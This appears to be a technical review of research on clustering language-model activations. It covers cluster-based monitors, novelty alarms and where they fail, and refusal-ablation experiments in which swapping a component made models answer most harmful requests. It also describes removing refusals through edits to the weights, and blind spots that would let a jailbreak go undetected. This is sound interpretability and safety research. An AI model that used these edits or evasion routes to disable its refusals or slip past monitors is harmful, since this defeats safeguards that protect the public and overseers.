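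The monitor needs more computation if it has to cover many layers. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by giving their probe every layer at once. The probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and it did worse with fewer layers. A separate dictionary of 5,129 exemplars for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would add about 12% to the model's computation. That is acceptable for some uses, but a linear probe on the same layers would add almost nothing, so the argument for clusters has to be based on what they detect.

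### Distance as a sign of unfamiliar input

The region's number can't show that an input is unfamiliar, but the distance to the nearest exemplar might. In the first version of the paper, Rumbelow measured this distance for 20,000 activations from each of three kinds of text: new text from the Pile, which was used to build the dictionaries; Bulgarian Wikipedia, chosen because the Pile contains little Bulgarian; and random tokens. The revised version omits this experiment.

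The table gives the average cosine distances in Gemma-2-2B-it, along with the threshold for joining a region during construction.

| Dictionary | Joining threshold | Pile | Bulgarian | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, 5,796 regions | 0.780 | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.736 |
| Layer 20, 686 regions | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| Layer 20, 176 regions | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.840 |
| Layer 4, 491 regions | 0.859 | 0.709 | 0.766 | 0.797 |

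Random tokens were further from the exemplars than Pile text in every dictionary, but the differences were small. In the finest dictionary, the average distances correspond to angles of about 70 degrees for Pile text and 75 degrees for random tokens. How well a monitor could classify a single token depends on how much individual distances vary. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both kinds of text, the 0.074 gap between the averages would give an AUROC of only 0.74. Combining many tokens would help, unless their distances all rise and fall together.

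The joining threshold would make a poor alarm. Even random tokens have an average distance below it in every row, so a typical random token would join an existing region and raise no alarm. The threshold should at least cause few false alarms. The final batch of 16,384 activations produced no new region, which suggests that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 Pile activations lie beyond it. The true rate may be higher, because construction stops at the first such batch and neighbouring tokens are not independent. A more sensitive threshold would have to be set using held-out traffic, for instance at the distance that only 0.1% of ordinary requests exceed.

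Unfamiliar text isn't necessarily harmful, as the Bulgarian text shows. Its average distance is between those of Pile text and random tokens in most of the dictionaries, and slightly below that of Pile text in one. A monitor sensitive enough to flag it would flag harmless users who write in less common languages. Building the dictionary from a service's own traffic would reduce this problem but not remove it. Conversely, a harmful request in everyday English might be close to an existing exemplar.

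The layer also matters. For dictionaries built at the same percentile, random tokens were 0.088 further away than Pile text at layer 4 and 0.049 further at layer 20. Rumbelow suggests that later layers pull unusual inputs back towards typical activations. An early layer might therefore be better for detecting unfamiliar input, even though the layers that best separate harmful requests come later. A monitor could use a separate dictionary for each task.

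#### An earlier detector

Using distance to reject requests is older than this dictionary method. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a related measure to detect strange or harmful requests, and it worked best in the middle layers. Their measure resembled the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much activations normally vary in each direction:

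d(a)² = (a − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here μ is the average of the reference activations and C is their covariance, which describes their spread. A step in a direction where activations vary little therefore counts for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary more, as with the stretched region in the earlier mixture example.

The Mahalanobis distance treats all ordinary activations as one stretched cloud. A dictionary of exemplars can represent several separate groups, but it doesn't capture the shape of each one. The mixtures of factor analyzers described earlier represent both the groups and their shapes, and an unusually low probability density under such a mixture could serve as a novelty alarm. Comparing these mixtures with exemplars as novelty alarms would be worthwhile.

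### What clusters could add to a probe

Clusters could make alarms easier to review. A probe returns a score, whereas a cluster monitor can also show the region and the prompt that founded it. If the 10,940 alarms in the earlier example fell into 160 regions, reviewers could read ten from each, or at most 1,600, to see which regions mostly produce false alarms. They should still read more alarms from regions that look harmless, because a sample of ten could miss a few jailbreaks among many ordinary requests.

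A developer could also save activations that are far from every exemplar and cluster them separately. A single strange request is hard to interpret, but fifty similar ones from different users might reveal a new type of jailbreak before anyone has labelled an example. They might equally come from a popular new game or a change in the format of an app's requests, so someone would have to read them. Clusters could help find new kinds of requests without labels, which is their main potential advantage over a probe trained on known attacks.

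Changes in the number of requests in existing regions might be informative too. Suppose a region normally receives about 100 of 100,000 daily requests, with a standard deviation of about 10 if requests are independent. A day with 160 would be six standard deviations above the average, which is unusual even when the developer watches 5,000 regions. Real requests are not independent, since a news story or a school assignment can lead many people to ask the same thing, so the developer would need to compare the increase with normal variation between days. The developer could detect a coordinated campaign this way, but could not tell from the count which of the 160 requests belong to it.

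All of these uses depend on the text used to build the dictionary. If a jailbreak was common in that text, its activations may be close to an exemplar of their own, so a novelty alarm would miss it. The alarm could also miss a gradual change of persona if no single activation along the way is unusual.

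## What happens when a cluster's component is removed?

A region can predict refusals without influencing them, so researchers need ablation to test whether it helps cause them. In Rumbelow's later experiment on refusal, removing the component linked to harmful requests had no effect on one model's compliance and a moderate effect on another's. Setting that component to its usual value for harmless requests made both models answer about nine in ten of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

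### Removal, swap and replacement

Suppose h is an activation and we have chosen one or more regions. The span of their means contains every vector that a weighted sum of the means can produce. The projection P picks out the part of h that lies in this span, and removal subtracts it:

h′ = h − Ph

With a single region, Ph is the component of h along that region's mean. With several regions, the means usually overlap, so subtracting the component along each mean separately would remove the shared part more than once. Projecting onto the span of the means avoids this.

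A swap removes the same part of the activation, then adds the corresponding part of b, the average activation for benign prompts:

h′ = h − Ph + Pb

Two other edits change the whole activation. One replaces it with a centroid, and the other moves it part of the way there. For example, take h = (3, 1, 2) and b = (−1, 4, 0), and let P keep only the first coordinate:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) |
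| Removal | (0, 1, 2) |
| Swap | (−1, 1, 2) |
| Halfway to the benign mean | (1, 2.5, 1) |
| Replacement by the benign mean | (−1, 4, 0) |

Removal and the swap leave the second and third coordinates unchanged. If those coordinates represent the topic of the request, both edits preserve that information, while replacement erases it.

An experiment with the Qwen dictionary of 2,048 clusters replaced the activation at layer 20 for only the last token of the prompt. The new activation had the direction of the chosen centroid but kept the original distance from the average of all activations. One cluster consists mainly of the word "org" in Java import statements. For a prompt that ended in "import java", the unedited model continued with Java's standard packages, but with this cluster's centroid it continued with packages whose names begin with "org". In a second example, the prompt broke off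 mid-sentence, and the centroid of a cluster for full stops made the model start a new sentence.

These two examples show that a centroid can determine what comes next, but not how often it does. Replacement would also be hard to interpret as a test of refusal. If a model gave a harmless answer after we replaced its activation with the centroid of harmless requests, the replacement might have stopped the refusal or just erased information about the question.

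Moving an activation part of the way towards a centroid keeps some of the original activation. Shafran and colleagues use this method for centroids because a centroid is a position in activation space. The directions within a region are displacements, so they add those to the activation instead. In the region for film and television genres, moving towards the centroid made the names of many genres more likely, while adding one of the region's directions made words related to fantasy more likely. But partial movement weakens everything else in the activation by the same proportion, including the topic of the request. The swap is more selective if the chosen span contains little besides the behaviour.

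### Why zero may be the wrong value

Removing a component sets it to zero, which only amounts to "absent" if ordinary activations have no such component. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that ordinary activations often do have one. Suppose harmless requests average 5 along some direction and harmful ones average 9. Removal sets the value to 0 for every request, which is further from the harmless average than 9 is. Later layers then receive a value that may never have occurred in training.

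Their correction uses two labelled averages, n for harmless requests and m for harmful ones. With r = m − n, and P now projecting onto r alone, the edited activation is

v′ = v − Pv + Pn + αr

At α = 0, the component takes its average value for harmless requests, and at α = 1, its average value for harmful ones. The α = 0 case is the same as the swap, except that the direction comes from labelled examples rather than clusters.

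The effects of the two edits differed most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer. Removal alone made this model produce nonsense, whereas the corrected edit kept its text coherent and still prevented refusal. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, and in some of them no method fully controlled refusal.

Setting the component to zero can also change it too little. In the worked example, the harmful activation has a value of 3 and the benign mean has −1, so removal covers only three of the four units between them. If the model refuses whenever the value is above −0.5, removal won't change its decision, but swapping in the benign mean will. Marshall and colleagues found that even moving to the harmless average was not quite enough in Llama 3 8B. They controlled refusal most reliably at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly beyond the harmless and harmful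 averages.

### The refusal intervention

Rumbelow tested removal and the swap on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the means of the harmful regions found by clustering. Each model received 32 harmful requests and answered none of them without an edit. The table shows how often each model complied when edited at layer 14, where the swap worked best in both.

| Edit | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
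| None | 0% | 0% |
| Removal of the harmful component | 0% | 34% |
| Swap to the benign value | 88% | 91% |
| Control: span of benign regions | 0% | 0% |
| Control: random directions | 0% | 0% |

The swap's effect is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Gemma complied with 28 of the 32 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of about 72% to 95%. Llama complied with 29 (about 76% to 97%), and after removal it answered 11 (about 20% to 52%). Even a result of 0 out of 32 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. These ranges assume that the requests are independent and typical of harmful requests in general. Gemma's best-separated layer also has 37 wholly harmful regions, more than the number of requests, so the test cannot show whether the swap works for every kind of harm.

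Swapping along random directions tests whether any disturbance would produce compliance, but this disturbance is probably too weak. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, 40 random directions contain on average less than 2% of the squared length of the difference between two activations, so the swap would hardly change the activation. The span of benign regions is a better control because it also comes from real activations and is likely to contain more of what varies between prompts. Swapping along it did not produce compliance, which suggests that the harmful regions contain something specific to refusing these requests. A useful third control would be a random edit scaled to change the activation by the same distance as the harmful-region swap.

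#### The layer matters

The swap had little effect at most of the other layers Rumbelow tried. Its effect was also much weaker at the layers that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 17 in Llama.

This may be because the model has already used the information by then. If layers 15 to 17 turn "this request is harmful" into "begin with a refusal", the first component may still be easy to read at layer 18 even though changing it no longer matters. A researcher could test this by making the swap at layer 14 and checking which regions the activations fall in at layer 18. If the swap works by changing the model's assessment of the request, the activations for edited requests should fall in benign regions.

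The best layer, layer 14, is just over halfway through Gemma's 26 layers and just under halfway through Llama's 32. Marshall and colleagues also found that edits worked best near the middle of a model, and that editing at a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense. A researcher therefore has to find the right layer by trying edits.

### Why the first experiment looked different

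In Rumbelow's May 2026 post, removal alone seemed to be enough to stop most refusals. Removing the direction of one region's exemplar from Gemma's activations at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful prompts from about 98% to 2%. But in the later experiment, removal produced no compliance in the same model.

The first experiment counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, while the second counted compliance only when the model gave a substantive answer. An incoherent, evasive or off-topic reply is therefore a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. For example, if an edit turns 100 refusals into 2 refusals, 10 useful answers and 88 pieces of broken text, the refusal rate falls to 2%, but the compliance rate is only 10%. Zhong and Li's compliant persona direction had a similar effect on Llama.

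Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) scored replies in two ways in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the full paper on their labelled refusal direction. One score checked for refusal phrases, and the other used a separate model to judge whether the content was unsafe. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate and also produced unsafe answers, so the drop in refusals was not just due to broken text. The May post has no such second score, so its 2% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests Gemma answered.

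The set-ups differed as well:

| | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma | 20 | 14, for the main result |
| Direction removed | one exemplar | span of region means |
| Prompts used to build clusters | 600 | 2,352 |
| Test prompts | 50 | 32 |
| Success measured by | no refusal phrase | substantive answer |

The choice between exemplars and means had a large effect within the first experiment. Removing the region's mean direction reduced refusals by 40 to 60 percentage points less than removing the exemplar's, even though the two directions had a cosine of about 0.94. Rumbelow's explanation is that the exemplar lies almost exactly on the direction that the model uses to decide on refusal. If the removed direction has a cosine of 0.94 with the true one, the share of the original signal that remains is

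1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12

and this 12% may be enough to trigger a refusal.

The calculation is correct, but it is less clear why a single activation should lie closer to the true direction than an average of several hundred. A single activation also reflects its request's topic and wording, which averaging tends to cancel out. Rumbelow points out that about a quarter of the region's members were not refusals, so its mean also includes ordinary requests. Averaging only the refused members would test this explanation, which would be wrong if that average still worked less well than the exemplar.

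The 98-to-2 result was also one of the strongest among many. Rumbelow rebuilt the dictionary 22 times, varying the resolution and the order of the text. Removing the exemplar's direction had no effect in 11 cases, reduced refusals by 2 to 12 percentage points in five, and reduced them by 64 to 98 points in six. The median reduction was about one point. A researcher who built only one dictionary would therefore have been more likely to see almost no effect than a large one.

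As a control in the first experiment, Rumbelow also removed the direction of a region with few or no refusals for most of the dictionaries, choosing the region to match the refusal region as closely as possible in size and coherence. This never changed the refusal rate. At one resolution, though, the sizes can't have been close, because the refusal region held 405 of the 600 final activations, leaving at most 195 for any other region. The control makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

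No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their contributions are hard to separate. The measure alone could explain the whole gap between the two removal results, because a compliance rate of zero doesn't mean that every reply was a refusal. Scoring the replies from the first experiment for substantive answers would show how much of the gap remains.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Rumbelow describes the exemplar direction in the first experiment as necessary but not sufficient for refusal. This means that removing the direction stops refusal, but adding it does not produce refusal.

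Rumbelow tested whether the exemplar's direction was sufficient to cause refusal by adding it to the activations of harmless prompts. At low strengths, nothing changed. At a higher strength, the model produced repetitive text with apologetic openings. The phrase detector counted these outputs as refusals, although they declined nothing in particular. At the highest strength, the text broke down completely. By contrast, when Arditi and colleagues added their labelled direction to harmless requests, the models gave coherent refusals with reasons.

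Arditi and colleagues added a vector whose length was set by the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, whereas Rumbelow used four fixed strengths, which may have skipped or exceeded the useful range. Arditi and colleagues also chose their direction from many candidates partly because adding it induced refusal, while Rumbelow chose a region only by its refusal rate. The exemplar might be part of how the model decides to refuse without containing what the model needs to write a refusal, as Rumbelow suggests, or the test might have been too crude to tell.

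A component can also contribute to refusal without being necessary for it. If either of two components can trigger a refusal, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Gemma may have had this kind of redundancy in the later experiment. Removing the harmful component left compliance at zero, but setting it to the benign value raised compliance to 88%.

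In Gemma, the benign value, together with the rest of the activation, was enough for the model to answer most of the requests. But the swap doesn't show that the harmful component is necessary for refusal, because the model may refuse unless it detects a sign that the request is ordinary. If so, adding such a sign would work better than removing a sign of harm. The reverse swap, which would give harmless requests the harmful value, could help distinguish these explanations. If Gemma then refused them coherently, the harmful value would be enough to cause refusal in an otherwise ordinary request.

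Even a strong labelled direction is necessary in some contexts but not in others. Arditi and colleagues edited models so that they could no longer represent the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The edited Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but to only 22.6% with its default one, which includes safety guidelines. Apparently, the model could still avoid harmful answers when instructed to. For a Qwen model of the same size, the system prompt made little difference.

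### Side effects

An edit that stops refusals may also change replies to ordinary requests. The compliance figures do not measure this, because they come only from harmful requests. A fuller test would also compare the edited and unedited models on harmless questions, mathematics and general knowledge.

The size of the span is one reason for concern. Removing a single direction from Gemma's activations changes one dimension out of 2,304, while a swap over the means of 40 regions can give 40 dimensions the same values for every prompt. Since harmful regions tend to differ by topic, some of those dimensions probably distinguish topics such as fraud and weapons, and losing part of that distinction may make the edited model's answers less precise. Using fewer regions would reduce the damage but might leave more refusals in place.

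Arditi and colleagues report that removing their single direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. The damage appears to be greater in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested the same kind of removal on four such models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 80% of the problems would then solve between 56% and 76%. The paper concludes that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models.

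Rumbelow's experiments did not involve reasoning models. The choice of activations for a cluster method would also be less clear with these models, since they may settle on a refusal hundreds of tokens after the request ends. Regions built from the last token of the prompt might not reflect that decision.

Edits can also remove refusals that the model should keep. Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of benign prompts, but it also sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones. The model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

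Applying an edit only under certain conditions could limit these effects. Activation capping, for example, changes an activation only when it has moved too far from the assistant persona. A swap could similarly apply only when an activation falls in a particular region, leaving other requests unaffected.

### Legitimate uses and misuse

One legitimate use of temporarily suppressing refusal is auditing. When a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous subject, an auditor can't tell whether it could have answered. Suppressing refusal lets the auditor test this under controlled conditions. Because the edit may also reduce the model's ability, the result is best treated as a lower bound. For example, if the edited model scores 40% on a test and the edit reduced its score by 30% of the original value, the unedited model would score about 57%.

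Auditors can also use ablation to check how robust safety training is. If changing a few directions removes almost all refusals, the training has left the model's ability to help with harmful requests largely intact. A developer could repeat the test after each round of training to see whether the same edit still works. The swap succeeded in Gemma where removal failed, so a model that passes a removal-only test may still be vulnerable.

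Clusters could be more useful than a single direction for reducing over-refusal. Suppose one region consists mostly of harmless questions about computer security that a model wrongly refuses. A developer could apply the swap only in that region and leave refusals of other topics unchanged. The main risk is that harmful requests about computer security might fall in the same region, and the model would then answer those too. The developer would therefore need examples of both harmful and harmless requests from that region before using the edit. Nobody appears to have tested such an edit.

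The same methods can disable safeguards. Someone who uses a model only through a company's website or API normally cannot change its activations, but anyone who has the weights can. Arditi and colleagues showed that a user can also make an equivalent change permanent by editing the weights, with less effort than earlier approaches based on fine-tuning. They concluded that the open models of 2024 were defenceless against this. A developer who releases weights should therefore expect some users to remove refusals, and should judge the risk of the release by what the model could do without them.

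It is less clear how much clusters add to this risk. Rumbelow argues that, for models of this size, the method makes misuse no easier than published work on refusal directions already had, although dictionaries that take little compute to build could make such edits easier to apply on a large scale. For refusal, the additional risk is probably small, since a difference of averages is simpler to compute than a dictionary and already works well. The risk could be larger for safeguards that are hard to find with labelled examples, because clustering is mainly meant to find structure without labels. Shafran and colleagues similarly warn that people could use their mixtures to evade safety measures or amplify undesirable behaviour.

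## Where do cluster handles fail?

An activation usually carries several kinds of information, but most clustering methods assign it to a single cluster based on overall similarity. A behaviour that adds a small, steady component to thousands of activations can therefore lack a cluster of its own.

### Weak features are divided among stronger ones

Rumbelow illustrates the problem with colour words. Suppose the activation at a colour word is the sum of a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language and the weakest for the grammatical role. If, for example, their weights are 3, 2 and 1 and all the features are at right angles, every activation has a squared length of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The cosine of two activations is then the sum of the squared weights of the features they share, divided by 14. The table compares other words with the French word for "red" used as a noun, leaving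 out centring for simplicity.

| Word | Shared features | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| French "red", adjective | colour, language | 0.93 |
| English "red", noun | colour, role | 0.71 |
| English "red", adjective | colour | 0.64 |
| French "blue", noun | language, role | 0.36 |
| French "blue", adjective | language | 0.29 |

Any region around this noun that is wide enough to include the French words for "blue" also includes the English word "red". With ten colours, two languages and three roles, a coarse dictionary has ten regions, one for each colour. A finer one that also separates the languages has 10 × 2 = 20, and the finest, which separates the roles as well, has 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The French words are then spread across 30 regions, and no single region covers them all. A researcher could label all 30 and treat them as one group, but this takes many examples, since sixty labelled French words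 would provide only two per region on average.

Rumbelow's experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red" shows the same effect in Gemma-2-2B. As the threshold varied, agreement with the ordered colour pairs peaked at 0.99 (1 is a perfect match) with seven regions and fell to 0.46 with 29. The pairs were therefore clear only within a limited range of thresholds, which Rumbelow could recognise because the correct pairs were known. In another version, yellow appeared only in brackets. It had no region of its own, but at a finer threshold it split the regions for red and blue in two.

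The distances to other regions can preserve some information that the nearest region leaves out. With three regions, one for each final colour, the second-nearest region was always the one for the colour in brackets. This may not work in a large dictionary, where the second-nearest region is often a variant of the nearest. In the 60-region example, the region closest to French "red" as a noun is French "red" in another role, which adds no information about the language.

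The strongest feature also depends on the data. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations from languages with different scripts, such as English, Chinese and Greek, occupy separate areas of activation space. Adding the difference between the Chinese and English averages at layer 16 often makes the model predict a Chinese character next. A dictionary built from such text might well have a region for each language. However, the paper plots the activations in a plane defined by the differences between the languages, so the languages would appear separate even if other features were stronger.

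A researcher can take advantage of this dependence by choosing activations in which features other than the behaviour vary less. Rumbelow's harmful regions come from the last token of the prompt, which is always the same, so the current word can't dominate the clusters. Asking each persona the same questions would similarly reduce the influence of the topic.

An SAE can represent colour, language and role with separate features, but it too has trouble when features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. Clustering has the same limit, because no activation contains one feature without the other. In a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

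SAEs can also miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but the features they recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Switching from clusters to an SAE therefore doesn't guarantee that a rare behaviour will get its own feature.

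### One concept in several regions

Tyagi's objection about happiness applies to concepts that are strong enough to affect the clusters but are still split among them, with happiness about sunshine in one cluster and happiness about food in another. If a concept is spread evenly over ten regions, a monitor watching one of them will miss 90% of the cases. Scoring activations by their similarity to that region's mean may catch more cases than checking membership, because activations in the other nine regions can also resemble the mean.

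Grouping neighbouring regions can help to recover a concept that is split between them. Shafran and colleagues linked each region of their mixtures to its nearest neighbours and followed the links outwards from a chosen region. In one case, the links connected separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. But the links don't show where a concept ends. A language model judged that at least two of a region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme in only 36% of cases, so merging every region with its three nearest neighbours would often combine unrelated concepts.

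Rumbelow replied to Tyagi that the model itself may have two representations of happiness. Tyagi agreed that this is possible, but argued that sparsity assumes only that few features are active on each input. This doesn't impose human concepts on a model, and it may bring a method closer to what the model does. To help decide between these accounts, we could compute the difference between activations for happy and sad text about sunshine, then add it to activations for text about food. If the food text became happier, the two regions would probably share a component that clustering had divided. If only text about sunshine became happier, two separate representations would be more plausible.

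The refusal swap uses the span of the means of all the harmful regions, so it doesn't depend on finding a single region. This works when labels can identify every relevant region. It doesn't help with an unknown behaviour, where a researcher may find one region and not realise there are others.

### A different order gives different regions

In leader clustering, reshuffling the data moves the regions, as in the earlier example with five vectors. Rumbelow proposes a score that predicts which regions are likely to survive:

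D = log₁₀(n × c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the region's coherence, which is higher when its members agree more closely. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores log₁₀(250) ≈ 2.4, while one with 20 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores log₁₀(16.2) ≈ 1.2. The idea is that the mean is more precise when it averages more activations or when those activations agree more closely.

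To test the score on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow built five dictionaries at each of three resolutions, varying the order of the data. For each pair of dictionaries, an algorithm matched regions so that their means were as similar as possible overall. A region's stability is the average cosine between its mean and the means of its matches. The table gives the average stability of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring fifths of regions, and the rank correlations between stability and two predictors.

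| Average number of regions | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Correlation with D | Correlation with log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 303 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The score is useful for ranking regions, but most of its predictive power comes from the number of members. Coherence raises the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.05. Even the most stable regions move noticeably. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a cosine of 0.6 is about 53 degrees.

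Filtering by this score could remove the regions that matter most for safety. A rare jailbreak might produce a small, tight region, which would rank below a large, loose region of ordinary text. Rumbelow suggests discarding low-scoring regions before further analysis, which makes sense for a general map of the model. But for rare behaviours, it would be better to rebuild the dictionary several times and check whether a small region keeps appearing.

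The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector (which determines when it is active) and its decoder vector (which determines what it adds to the reconstruction) each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the same counterpart in the other SAE. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

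The comparison shows that clustering is not unusual in being unstable, but not that it is more stable than an SAE. Clusters look somewhat more stable because, in Rumbelow's test, the three highest-scoring fifths all have an average cosine above 0.7 at every resolution. But the two studies used different models, Paulo and Belrose's criterion was stricter because it required two vectors to match, and Rumbelow's averages leave out regions that had no counterpart.

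Unstable regions may still be useful. Paulo and Belrose found that some features that appeared in only one SAE had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that an SAE is a practical way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. This could also be true of clusters, although instability matters more for interventions. Across 22 builds of the first refusal dictionary, which varied in order and resolution, removing the chosen exemplar's direction sometimes stopped nearly all refusals and often did nothing.

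Some of the instability may be impossible to fix. Rumbelow points out that if activations are spread evenly through a large area, there are no natural borders, and any division will be arbitrary. Okcu and colleagues may have found such a case in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, where a density-based method left most sentences outside any cluster.

### The most prominent feature may be the wrong one

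A stable cluster can still correspond to something irrelevant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested unsupervised methods for finding out what a model knows. For each film review, they made two texts, one stating that the review was positive and one that it was negative. They normalised the activations for the positive and negative texts separately to remove the effect of the added word, then applied several methods, including PCA and k-means with two clusters.

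The methods recovered the sentiment of ordinary reviews well. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, k-means and PCA separated the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the clusters separated the prompts by her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

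Results were more encouraging in a third version, in which Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for opposite answers to a statement and its negation, predicted Alice's wrong answers. K-means and PCA mostly gave the correct topic, so an implicit opinion affected these two methods less than a word or opinion stated outright.

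This was a hard test for k-means because two clusters can capture only one distinction. In a plot of the prompts with Alice's stated opinion, each of the two main groups contained smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. A dictionary with more regions might have separated all four smaller groups. Researchers could then have used labels to identify the regions for sentiment, as they currently do to find cluster handles for refusal. But when nobody knows which distinction to look for, the most obvious groups may reflect the prompt's wording or a character's opinions.

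Differences between clusters mostly reflect prominent features, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) removes these differences before applying an unsupervised probe for knowledge. It averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, clusters the averages, and normalises each cluster separately. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tried this normalisation on some of its data and concluded that it did not meaningfully change the overall results.

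In the same paper, adding sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) as a distracting feature to a set of mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. A difference in punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a difference in grammatical tense by less than two. The paper suggests that sycophancy is more salient to the model. If so, socially meaningful features may be more likely than superficial ones to hide the behaviour of interest.

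Some distinctions may not be salient to a model at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model had to choose the better of two poems, and the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The unsupervised method did no better than guessing. The researchers had designed the task to be impossible by giving the model no information about this preference. Similarly, a company's safety policy may prohibit some requests and allow others that a model treats as similar, and clustering the model's activations is unlikely to separate them.

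### Would an untrained model pass the same tests?

Readable clusters may not reflect anything the model has learned. Even with random weights, a transformer produces similar activations for repeated uses of the same word, so those activations could form a convincing cluster for the word "in".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility for SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then explained each feature and used the explanation to predict which tokens would activate it. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. In a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a word a new random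 input vector. Accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests that it depends heavily on recognising repeated words.

Trained models did differ from random ones in that their features became less tied to individual words in later layers. The readability score did not capture this difference. The gap between trained and random versions was larger for smaller models, so the problem is not equally severe in all models.

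Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), predicting labels from a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). The standard tests therefore provide little evidence that the learned features are better than nearly random ones.

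Clusters have passed some controls, but Rumbelow's paper reports no test on a randomly initialised model. Rumbelow compared harmful regions with shuffled labels, clusters of word counts and the models before instruction tuning, and compared the interventions with random directions. Shuffling the labels in the base models reduced the share of harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions to almost nothing, so region size alone doesn't explain even these models' partial separation of harmful prompts.

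This gap matters more for some results than for others. A random model has no refusals to remove, so it can't explain why the swap at layer 14 made trained models comply. Base and tuned models share an architecture, so the difference between them would also be hard to attribute to it. Concept detection is more doubtful, because word counts alone do almost as well as clusters on AxBench. The test in which a language model tells a real cluster from a decoy set is probably the most vulnerable, because a cluster of identical words would pass whether it came from a trained or an untrained model.

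### What a region number leaves out

Replacing an activation with the index of its nearest region discards most of its detail. The index contains at most log₂ 203 ≈ 7.7 bits with 203 regions and 14.3 bits with 20,295 regions, while an activation in Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers.

In Rumbelow's SAEBench test, the accuracy of classifiers using regions, as a percentage of that of classifiers using the average activations, rose with the number of regions:

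| Regions | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages make the loss look small because guessing already gives a fairly high accuracy. Classifiers using the average activations were wrong 4.1% of the time. The error rate was about three times as high with the finest dictionary, at about 13%, and reached 21% with the coarsest. Going from 5,129 to 20,295 regions improved relative accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so adding more regions may not close the gap.

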